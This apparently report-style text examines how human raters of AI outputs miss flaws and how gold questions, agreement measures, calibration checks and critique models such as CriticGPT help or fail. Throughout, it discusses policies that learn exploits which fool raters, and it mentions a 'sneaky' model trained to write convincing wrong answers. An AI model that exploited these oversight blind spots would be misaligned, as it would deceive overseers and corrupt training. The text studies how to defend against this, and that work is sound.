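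A developer could change how raters use their time by requiring them to say what evidence would show an answer to be wrong and where they looked for it. Raters then couldn't present an unsuccessful search for supporting evidence as a check. Reviewers could also see whether the search could have found such evidence.

### When most outputs are sound

The freelancers knew they would see wrong answers fairly often. Raters who judge a capable model may go through dozens of sound outputs before they meet a flawed one, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%.

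A person can miss a target because they can't distinguish it from its surroundings or because they demand too much evidence before reporting it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these causes. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was none, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction was very consistent.

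People may also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. With the detection rates in the model above, a rater who spends ten minutes on each output finds a flaw about once an hour if 30% of outputs are flawed, but only once every 32 hours if 1% are. Few people will keep searching carefully at that rate, especially if they are paid by the task.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts in which neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the bias.

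The one change that helped in that series was inserting short bursts of common targets, with feedback, between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. Searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. When nearly every item is sound, feedback on each one can make matters worse, because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger bias in studies that gave such feedback. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, feedback on every pair of texts improved detection, but each pair contained an AI-written text. These results suggest giving raters feedback during practice on batches with many flaws, and less feedback during routine work.

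The effect applies most directly when raters approve or reject single outputs. A rater who compares two answers must choose one, so they can't default to "no flaw". But if both answers are usually sound, the rater may get used to choosing by style and stop checking facts.

Rarity can have the opposite effect when a category has unclear boundaries. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received no feedback began to apply a category more broadly as clear examples became rarer. Raters looking for rude or harmful answers might therefore start to reject milder ones as the policy improves, while raters looking for a specific factual error become more likely to miss it.

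### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to think harder seldom changes how they work, so some designers make the extra thinking part of the task. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered a suggestion with an explanation, and on a quarter of the questions it identified the wrong ingredient.

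Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to request it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a snap judgment. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
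|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced the share of participants who copied its mistake from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct choices. People with no AI still did much better, so many participants over-relied on the AI and chose worse than they would have alone.

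Forcing people to think did not significantly improve their performance across all the questions. The overall figures imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, but only about 67% of the time with a forcing design. They had become more skeptical of good advice as well as bad. This can still be worthwhile in preference training, where occasionally rejecting good outputs does less harm than reliably approving bad ones.

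The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the results don't show that prior judgment works best. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and across the experiment people tended to handle the AI's mistakes worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A developer who chooses a rating interface based on raters' preferences may well pick the one that makes them least careful.

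A prior judgment protects raters only if they know enough to make one. In the meal task, people without AI picked the right ingredient from a list of roughly ten about half the time. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also judged every question before seeing the model's answer, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. The questions were specialized and had only two options, so many of their first judgments were probably little better than guesses, which people give up easily. For long answers, raters could instead write down in advance what a correct answer must contain, which they may be able to do even if they couldn't write the answer themselves.

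### Opposing arguments, checklists and discussion

Making people consider the other side is an old remedy for confirmation bias. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four difficult questions by consulting GPT-3.5, an older model. Half of them first read an argument by the model for each of the two possible answers. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to be conclusive. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

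The opposing arguments did help when the model's answer was wrong, and they made people less quick to adopt its view. This result needs replication, since it came from an exploratory analysis and each participant saw only one such question. The participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. They were less confident in a model that was usually right, much as the forcing designs made people more skeptical of good suggestions.

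A checklist can remind raters to open the sources or test unusual inputs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" began in fields such as medicine and aviation. It also warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which intervening as doctors made decisions improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases did.

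But a checklist only directs raters to problems its author thought of. The research questions that GPT-4 wrote for the freelancers were in effect a checklist for each answer, and most of them didn't help. Checklist items also go out of date as the policy changes, just as the examples in a training course do, so raters need some time for checks they choose themselves.

Raters who discuss an answer can share knowledge that only one of them has. In the Chromium OS study, developers who had often reviewed each other's code were more likely to catch security defects. But pairs who searched together for rare targets did no better, and two raters who discuss an answer from the start may both follow the first confident opinion. It is safer to have each rater record a verdict and any suspected flaws before they talk. If one of them has found a wrong citation, the other can check it in a minute. If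 neither has found anything, they should stop there, because agreeing would make them more confident without adding evidence.

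## What gold questions and calibration checks catch and what they miss

Raters' verdicts alone don't show whether they are noticing flaws, so developers use gold questions. They write or collect outputs with established verdicts, mix them unmarked into ordinary work, and compare each rater's verdicts with the answer key. Raters who score below a pass mark get more training or leave the project.

### Choosing the questions and the pass mark

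*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for gold questions in preference data. The answer must be certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a "wrong" choice doesn't reveal carelessness. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only when they recognize a gold question. An experiment with 90 online workers compared real preference questions with obvious attention checks, which told people which option to select. Workers who got every gold question right were more accurate on the rest of the work, and the gap was larger when the gold questions were real preference questions.

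Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) offers the square root of the number of labels a rater provides as a rule of thumb, so 400 labels call for 20 gold questions. The pool has to be much larger than the number each rater sees, because workers recognize and flag repeated questions. If a rater gets 20 questions a week from a pool of 50, about eight in the second week will be repeats. The correct answers should also vary, because a rater could pass by accepting everything if nearly all the gold outputs were sound. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) cites research in which workers were most precise when gold questions were evenly distributed.

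With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, a rater who is right with probability p on each question passes with probability

Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 17, 18, 19 and 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. The table compares this test with one with the same 85% pass mark but five times as many questions.

| Rater's true accuracy | Passes with 17 of 20 | Passes with 85 of 100 |
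|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 87% | 96% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% |
| 70% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | almost never |

The short test reliably catches people who click at random, but it is poor at separating good raters from mediocre ones. If half the raters are 90% accurate and half are 80% accurate, removing everyone who fails raises average accuracy only from 85% to 86.8% and also removes 13% of the better raters. Letting raters who fail take a second test would keep nearly all the better raters, but also about 65% of the weaker ones.

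More questions make the test more precise, but raters can adjust their effort in response. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that when a rater earns a bonus for passing and can choose how hard to work, more questions let the rater safely work only slightly harder than the pass mark requires. To keep effort at a given level, the developer has to adjust the pass mark and the bonus along with the number of questions.

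### Why a perfect score says little about new exploits

If a rater catches the flaw in all 300 flawed gold outputs, the developer can be fairly sure that the rater misses no more than about 1% of such flaws. A rater who missed 1% of them would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300. This is an example of the rule of three, under which the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

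This bound applies only to flaws like the ones tested. If the 300 outputs consist of 100 with invented quotations, 100 with arithmetic slips and 100 with failing programs, the bound for each kind is a looser 3%. There is no bound for kinds that aren't included. A rater who is right on 95% of the gold questions but falls for a new exploit every time will pass the 20-question test 98% of the time.

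Gold questions can only test for flaws that someone already knows about, while preference training favors outputs whose flaws nobody noticed. Automating the choice of questions can make this worse. Liu and colleagues choose comparisons where a reward model is most certain which answer people prefer. For the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. But a reward model can be just as certain about an exploit that raters consistently fall for, and the answer key may then list the exploit as correct. The researchers suggest having experts filter the candidates, which helps if the experts can see the flaw.

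### Measuring agreement

Where known answers are scarce, developers often measure how well raters agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two raters who each accept 90% of outputs at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two raters agreed on 85% of outputs, κ would be only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with more than two raters and incomplete data.

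Low agreement can expose unclear guidelines or careless work, but it can also come from differences in taste. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers compared the writing quality of human excerpts with that of excerpts from prompted AI models. Their agreement (κ) was 0.41, while that of general readers was 0.08. When the AI models were fine-tuned, the writers' κ rose to 0.67, but their preference switched from the human excerpts to the AI ones. κ measures only agreement, so it can't show which preference was better.

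When an exploit fools most raters, ranking raters by agreement can put the most accurate one last. For example, three raters might judge 100 outputs, of which 50 are sound, 30 have obvious flaws and 20 contain a well-hidden exploit. Raters A and B reject only the 30 with obvious flaws, so they agree perfectly (κ = 1). Rater C also rejects the 20 with the exploit and is right every time, but has a κ of only 0.6 with each of the others. A developer who removed the rater with the lowest agreement would remove C, the only one who caught the exploit.

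Shared mistakes also reduce the amount of evidence a panel provides. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges by comparing their choices with trusted labels. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel gives roughly as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The researchers' ten main judges had a ρ of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies were each 91 to 93% accurate on one dataset, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The same formula applies to people, though human raters may have quite different correlations. It can't be applied without some trusted answers, since agreement alone doesn't reveal which shared verdicts are errors.

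### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene method estimates each rater's error rates from overlapping verdicts, without known answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of labeled video clips, describes the usual procedure:

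1. Estimate the correct label for each item from the labels people gave.
2. Use these estimates to calculate each person's error rates.
3. Re-estimate the correct labels, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

The method estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can distinguish a rater who accepts too much from one who rejects too much. Imagine that 30% of outputs are flawed. Rater A rejects 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, while B and C each reject 40% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones. If A rejects an output and the others accept it, the odds that it is flawed are

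(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.6 / 0.95)² ≈ 1.54

That is a probability of 61%, so the method would side with A against the majority.

Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting when raters err in different ways. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item and error rates that depended on the true label. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

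But the method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. In the earlier example with 50 sound outputs, 30 obvious flaws and 20 exploits, A and B both miss the same 20 exploits. The verdicts can be reproduced exactly by treating A and B as flawless and C as someone who rejects 20 of 70 sound outputs. The true explanation fits worse because independent errors would rarely lead A and B to miss the same 20 flaws. The method therefore gives C, who made no mistakes, an error rate of 29% on sound outputs.

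*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty. GLAD doesn't solve this problem, because a question that capable raters reliably get wrong produces the same verdicts as an easy question with the opposite answer. Correlated errors can cause problems with real data too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges were AI models whose errors were highly correlated. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time and majority voting 72.0%.

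Asking more reviewers to confirm a label has the same weakness. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers confirm 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, two confirmations raise the odds that the label is right from 4:1 to 36:1, or from 80% to 97%. But if wrong labels come from a bias the reviewers share, they may confirm those 90% of the time too, and the probability stays at 80% however many reviewers confirm the label.

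Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when checks share a persistent bias, methods that assume the checks are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method considers both the possibility that the label is correct and the possibility that the checks share a bias, and decides when to stop seeking confirmation and get a new label or send the case to an arbiter. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked bias and correctness separately. Its decisions are guaranteed to be optimal only if the developer knows how the bias affects each kind of check, which they won't know for an exploit nobody has found.

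### Checking stated confidence

Raters can also state how likely their verdicts are to be right. They are well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%. A developer can check this by grouping a rater's answers to gold questions by stated confidence and comparing each group's accuracy with that confidence. This takes many answers, because in a group of 50 verdicts with a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy can easily be off by eight percentage points either way.

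To give raters a reason to report their confidence honestly, the developer can score them with a proper scoring rule, under which they get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the best-known example. If a rater gives a verdict a probability q of being right, the penalty is (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

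p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The rater's report, q, affects only the second term, which is zero only if q = p. A rater who is right 70% of the time and says so has an average penalty of 0.21. Claiming 90% confidence raises it to 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time.

Confidence ratings are useful for sending uncertain cases to experts and for spotting raters who overstate their confidence. They are less useful against a good exploit, because it makes raters confident in wrong verdicts. Suppose a rater is 90% confident in each of 1,000 verdicts and right about 900 of them. If a new exploit in five of the outputs fools the rater every time, accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, which is too little to notice, so the rater still looks well calibrated on average.

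### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests rely at some point on trusted answers, and even specialists get answers wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The researchers graded AI models on hard-to-guess final numerical answers, and at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases. It solved 49 of the 50 problems.

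If these had been gold questions, a rater who correctly approved Astra's answers would have lost marks. The researchers found the errors because a numerical answer either matches the key or doesn't, so each mismatch gave them a reason to look again. Gold questions for essays or advice rarely produce such a clear signal. If the rater and the key disagree about which of two essays is better, the developer will probably assume the rater is wrong.

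Faulty answer keys are common in difficult subjects. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six widely used sets of physics questions. They attributed 194 of 308 apparent model errors to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the models. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. One question didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. In CMT-Benchmark, which expert researchers wrote and the physicists audited in full, 30 of the 50 questions were faulty.

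A wrong answer key is especially harmful when its author fell for the same exploit as the raters. Suppose this happened on two of 20 gold questions, the pass mark is 17, and two raters each have a 90% chance of getting each of the other 18 questions right. The rater who sees through the exploit disagrees with the key on both faulty questions, so needs at least 17 of the other 18 and passes 45% of the time. The rater who falls for it matches the key on both, so needs only 15 of the other 18 and passes 90% of the time. Repeated testing would gradually remove raters who see through the exploit, and these are the raters the developer most needs.

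To limit this, developers can have two experts answer each gold question independently and let raters appeal with a specific reason. They can also look for questions that their best raters fail unusually often, since the answer key may be wrong. All of these checks fail if everyone involved falls for the exploit, but appeals let a single rater who notices it alert an expert.

### Fresh outputs, red-team items and delayed review

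The most direct way to find new exploits is to have experts carefully check a random sample of the current policy's outputs. If an exploit occurs in 0.5% of outputs, a sample of 200 contains at least one case with probability

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

A 95% chance of finding the exploit would take about 600 outputs. These figures assume that the experts recognize the exploit whenever they see it. If they recognize it only 60% of the time, the chance of finding it among 200 outputs falls to 45%. At 20 minutes per output and $150 an hour, checking 200 outputs costs $10,000.

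The developer has to repeat this during training, because an exploit that is rare at first can become common once training rewards it. If the exploit appears in 5% of outputs, a sample of 200 would contain about ten cases. One case is enough to start building new gold questions, but measuring how often raters miss the exploit requires many more, so the developer would have to search for similar outputs or write variations.

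Random expert checks also give raters a good reason to be careful, since any real task might be checked. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compared such checks with schemes that reward agreement between raters. If raters can coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, no scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honest, careful work earns the most. In the paper's simpler alternative, a trusted evaluator checks a random share of the work, and raters earn a reward for matching that evaluator and fixed pay for the rest. This gave stronger incentives with fewer trusted checks than the agreement-based schemes it examined, but it also rewards raters for copying the evaluator's mistakes.

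Red-team items are wrong outputs that someone has deliberately made convincing, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce them. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues selected some solutions whose flaws were hard to detect. They created others by prompting models to introduce flaws, which experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote. The developer knows where inserted flaws are, as with bugs inserted into code. But these flaws cover only what the red team thinks of, and they may differ from the ones the policy learns to produce in training.

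Training a model to fool raters would come closer to what happens in preference training. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier research on grade-school mathematics that trained a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions. The method requires problems with reliable answers, so it is hard to apply to the open-ended tasks where developers most need raters.

With delayed review, the developer keeps the outputs and verdicts and re-examines some of them when better evidence is available. By then a program may have failed in use, a forecast may have turned out wrong, or a stronger model may have found an error. The developer can correct the labels, recalculate the raters' scores and retrain the reward model, but the wrong labels may already have shaped the policy, and people may have used its outputs.

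Reviewing only disagreements saves expert time, but it can't find cases where the model and the answer key share the same mistake. It was enough to expose the faulty solutions in *TheoPhysEval*. On four of the six sets of physics questions, Ansari and colleagues likewise audited only questions where the grader had rejected all of one model's attempts. Delayed reviewers, like the experts who check cheaper raters' work, should therefore also examine a random sample of outputs that everyone approved.

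## How critique models are built and how many flaws they help raters find

Random expert checks can expose a new exploit, but experts have time to check only a small share of the outputs that raters judge. A critique model can examine every output and point out possible flaws for the rater to check. This helps only if the model finds real flaws that the rater would have missed and doesn't report so many false ones that the rater overlooks the real ones.

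### Critics that imitate human criticism

Saunders and colleagues built their critic in 2022 by training a language model to imitate human critiques. Contractors wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and news, and the model learned to answer them with short summaries. The contractors then criticized these summaries, and the researchers trained the model on more than 15,000 of the critiques. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected it to a video game. Contractors also marked which of the model's own critiques were helpful, so that it could learn to rank them.

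In the main experiment, raters had to find as many flaws as they could in each summary, with no time limit. Some of them also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, with the most promising first, and could adopt one with a click. Raters with no help found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries, while those with critiques found one in 78%. Those with critiques also rated the summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, typically missing information, but raters found more serious ones too.

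More critiques led to more reported flaws. In an earlier trial, raters reported 0.74 flaws per summary with no help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They spent about six minutes on each summary in all three cases.

The critic had learned from the same group of contractors as the raters, so it probably recognized few kinds of flaws that they didn't. In the earlier search model, it shortened the search (τ) but did little to raise the ceiling (c). Raters also edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so some of the increase could have come from accepting invalid ones.

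### Summaries written to mislead

To check this, Saunders and colleagues included summaries that contractors had written to mislead. Each summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that took readers a long time to notice. It might contradict something the text only implied, or omit an important detail that was easy to overlook. The contractor also described the intended flaw, so the researchers knew what raters should find.

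Raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This result is the closest to the adversarial case because each flaw was chosen to be hard to spot. But the people who chose the flaws were told to fool readers, not the critique model. Raters also still missed more than half of the flaws when they had critiques.

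The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the raters' other criticisms. They considered 71% of criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when raters worked without it. Since raters with help wrote more criticisms, these figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

A rise in the detection rate from 27% to 45% could still change what training rewards. Suppose raters comparing a misleading summary with an honest one always reject the misleading one when they find its flaw, and prefer it 80% of the time when they don't. The rise would then cut the misleading summary's share of the votes from 58% to 44%, so the learned reward would switch to favoring the honest one.

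Saunders and colleagues had less success when they tested comparisons directly. They measured whether critiques helped a single rater match the combined verdict of five unassisted people, which they treated as the truth. Critiques written by people helped, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise. The test could also miss the most valuable kind of help. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five people had overlooked, a rater who accepted it would have been marked wrong.

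A former colleague of the team, writing in the Alignment Forum post *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, called the research probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work in practice.

### How tampering made CriticGPT possible

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticize the code that ChatGPT wrote for users. Instead of only imitating human critiques, it learned through RLHF, so people had to judge which critiques were better. That is difficult if they don't know what is wrong with the code. The researchers got around this by tampering, which means deliberately inserting a known flaw. Training worked as follows:

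1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the program three times to confirm that it missed the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor compared three AI-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each one found the bug, missed other serious problems or invented any, and how good it was overall.
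4. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings and optimized the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers didn't strictly enforce the second step, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. They also updated the existing critic twice while collecting data, so contractors had to come up with bugs that a stronger critic would miss.

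The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better. They agreed much more often when they had a description of an inserted bug, which gave them a common standard. Critics trained without code with inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Before the researchers added the search described below, tampering had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Developers who use this method should therefore also include flaws from the policy's recent outputs.

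### Catching more flaws and inventing more

One user asked for a function that would open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass this check. But it also warned that opening files as read-only might create vulnerabilities, which greatly overstated a minor point.

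Reinforcement learning by itself made CriticGPT cautious. It invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did, but its critiques of naturally occurring errors could be less complete. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that produces longer critiques without retraining the model. The search forces the critic to start a comment by quoting part of the code, then samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes each quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search selects the one with the highest value of

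reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a reward model score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. The shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9 when λ = 0.1, but the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6 when λ = 0.3.

A longer list of suspected problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Among the models McAleese and colleagues tried, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They chose a setting that gave four comments on average, but they didn't know which setting would lead to the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings for each setting, which was too expensive.

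The best setting depends partly on how well raters recognize invented flaws. The table compares two hypothetical critics when 30% of outputs are flawed. It assumes that raters find no flaws by themselves but accept every real flaw the critic reports.

| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs where it reports the real flaw | 60% | 80% |
| Sound outputs where it invents a flaw | 10% | 40% |
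| Wrong verdicts if raters believe every comment | 19% | 34% |
| Wrong verdicts if raters reject 90% of invented flaws | 12.7% | 8.8% |

The thorough critic is better for raters who tend to spot invented flaws, but much worse for those who tend to accept them. Developers should therefore measure how often their raters accept invented flaws before asking the critic for longer lists.

### What CriticGPT caught

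CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries or the bugs were very hard to spot. They also believe that some people could have outperformed CriticGPT, but these contractors were typical of those who worked on ChatGPT.

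This test favored CriticGPT, which had trained on similar bugs. The researchers therefore also tested it on natural errors that raters had caught during ordinary ChatGPT work. On these errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Because someone had already found each error, the errors were easier for people, and this second test doesn't measure how well CriticGPT catches errors that every rater misses.

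Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than those written by contractors alone. The editing contractors deleted comments or kept them unchanged more often than they added their own, so they mainly filtered out bad comments while CriticGPT did most of the searching for flaws.

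CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

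The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. If the critic reported problems in half of the "flawless" answers, the rate across all of them would be at least 12%, but if it reported problems in a quarter, the rate could be as low as 6%, the same as without critiques. The researchers also didn't independently verify that the reported problems were real.

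The critic didn't significantly help contractors with difficult competition problems. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and they couldn't run the code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find both correct and incorrect solutions, but they gave contractors only one critique of each program. The researchers suspect the critic failed because it used much less computation than the search for solutions. It was an early version, used without the search for longer critiques, so a stronger critic might have done better. But preference training also searches through many outputs, so this result may better predict how critics perform under strong optimization pressure than the successes on ordinary code do.

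### Whether better ratings produce a better policy

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data. They didn't test this by training a policy on ratings made with critiques, because comparing it with a policy trained without them would have been expensive. They noted that the assumption might fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new systematic ones.

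OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to use similar critics in its own rating work. It acknowledged that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about problems the critics invented, and it reported no results for a policy trained on ratings made with critics' help.

The closest recent evidence comes from critics that replace the rater. Li and colleagues, whose EnGRICH graders criticize two answers before choosing the better one, used human critiques to teach them what to notice. During training, one helper model lists the key points that a good critique should cover. Another checks whether the grader's critique gets each point right, omits it or gets it wrong. If m points are right, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

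2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. If it had omitted the point it got wrong, it would have scored 0.75. The grader gets credit for its critique only when it also picks the right answer, so it can't gain by arguing well for the wrong one.

A 12-billion-parameter grader trained with this method averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when training rewarded only the choice. The method also made the critiques more reliable. When the grader chose correctly on one test set, an AI judge considered 17.1% of its critiques unreliable, compared with 25.8% when Li and colleagues removed the reward for good critiques.

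The researchers then used different graders to train a small policy. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the policy scored 84.8% before training. Its score fell to 83.7% with the grader trained only on choices, but rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. The policy also improved most with EnGRICH on two broader benchmarks. This supports the idea that better critiques can lead to a better policy. But the training run was short and used no human raters, so it doesn't show how well people judge answers when they use the critiques.

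### What newer training methods reward

CriticGPT's reward came from raters' opinions of its critiques, so a critique could get a high score by sounding useful. Newer methods often have a model revise its answer in response to the critique, then check whether the answer improved. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three kinds of reward. The first is based on the critique without a revision, the second only on whether the revised answer is better, and the third on both the critique and what the model did with it.

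A better answer alone is not reliable evidence of a good critique, because a model may fix its answer for unrelated reasons. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model to criticize a stronger one, and keeps a critique for training only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. *ReCrit* (2026) penalizes a model for giving up a correct answer because of unsupported criticism, and reports that this improved accuracy on science questions for models with four and nine billion parameters.

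The last two methods need questions with known answers, which the hardest rating tasks often don't have. They also reward critiques that help a model revise its answer, but a rater may need something different to verify an objection, such as a quotation from the source or an input that makes the program fail.

How well a critique model works depends heavily on the quality of the critiques it is trained on. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people with experience in film, games and motion design criticized AI-written descriptions of videos. A model revised each description using the critique, and the expert adjusted the critique until the revised description was accurate. The researchers then damaged these critiques in different ways and trained a model on each version. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two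 descriptions, where guessing gives 50%, and how closely its critiques matched the experts', measured by word overlap.

| Critiques used for training | Picked the better description | Critique score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques after a second check | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Expert critiques before the second check | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Explanation of how to fix the error removed | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| A necessary correction removed | 56.6% | 28.7 |
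| A correct point replaced with a false one | 47.1% | 21.9 |

False points did the most damage, but replacing a correct point also removes a needed correction. The difference between the last two rows is therefore a better estimate of the harm from the falsehood itself. The second check, a review by another expert, made a larger difference. It raised accuracy at picking the better description by nearly 17 percentage points, even though the experts had already passed six exams and completed a month of training.

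### Code reviewers with access to the whole project

CriticGPT commented on short programs without running them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer reviewer that can read the whole project and run code, which OpenAI trained as part of its coding model, Codex. In a test with GPT-5, these abilities helped the model find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Better access to evidence can therefore improve both coverage and accuracy, whereas changing λ improves one but worsens the other.

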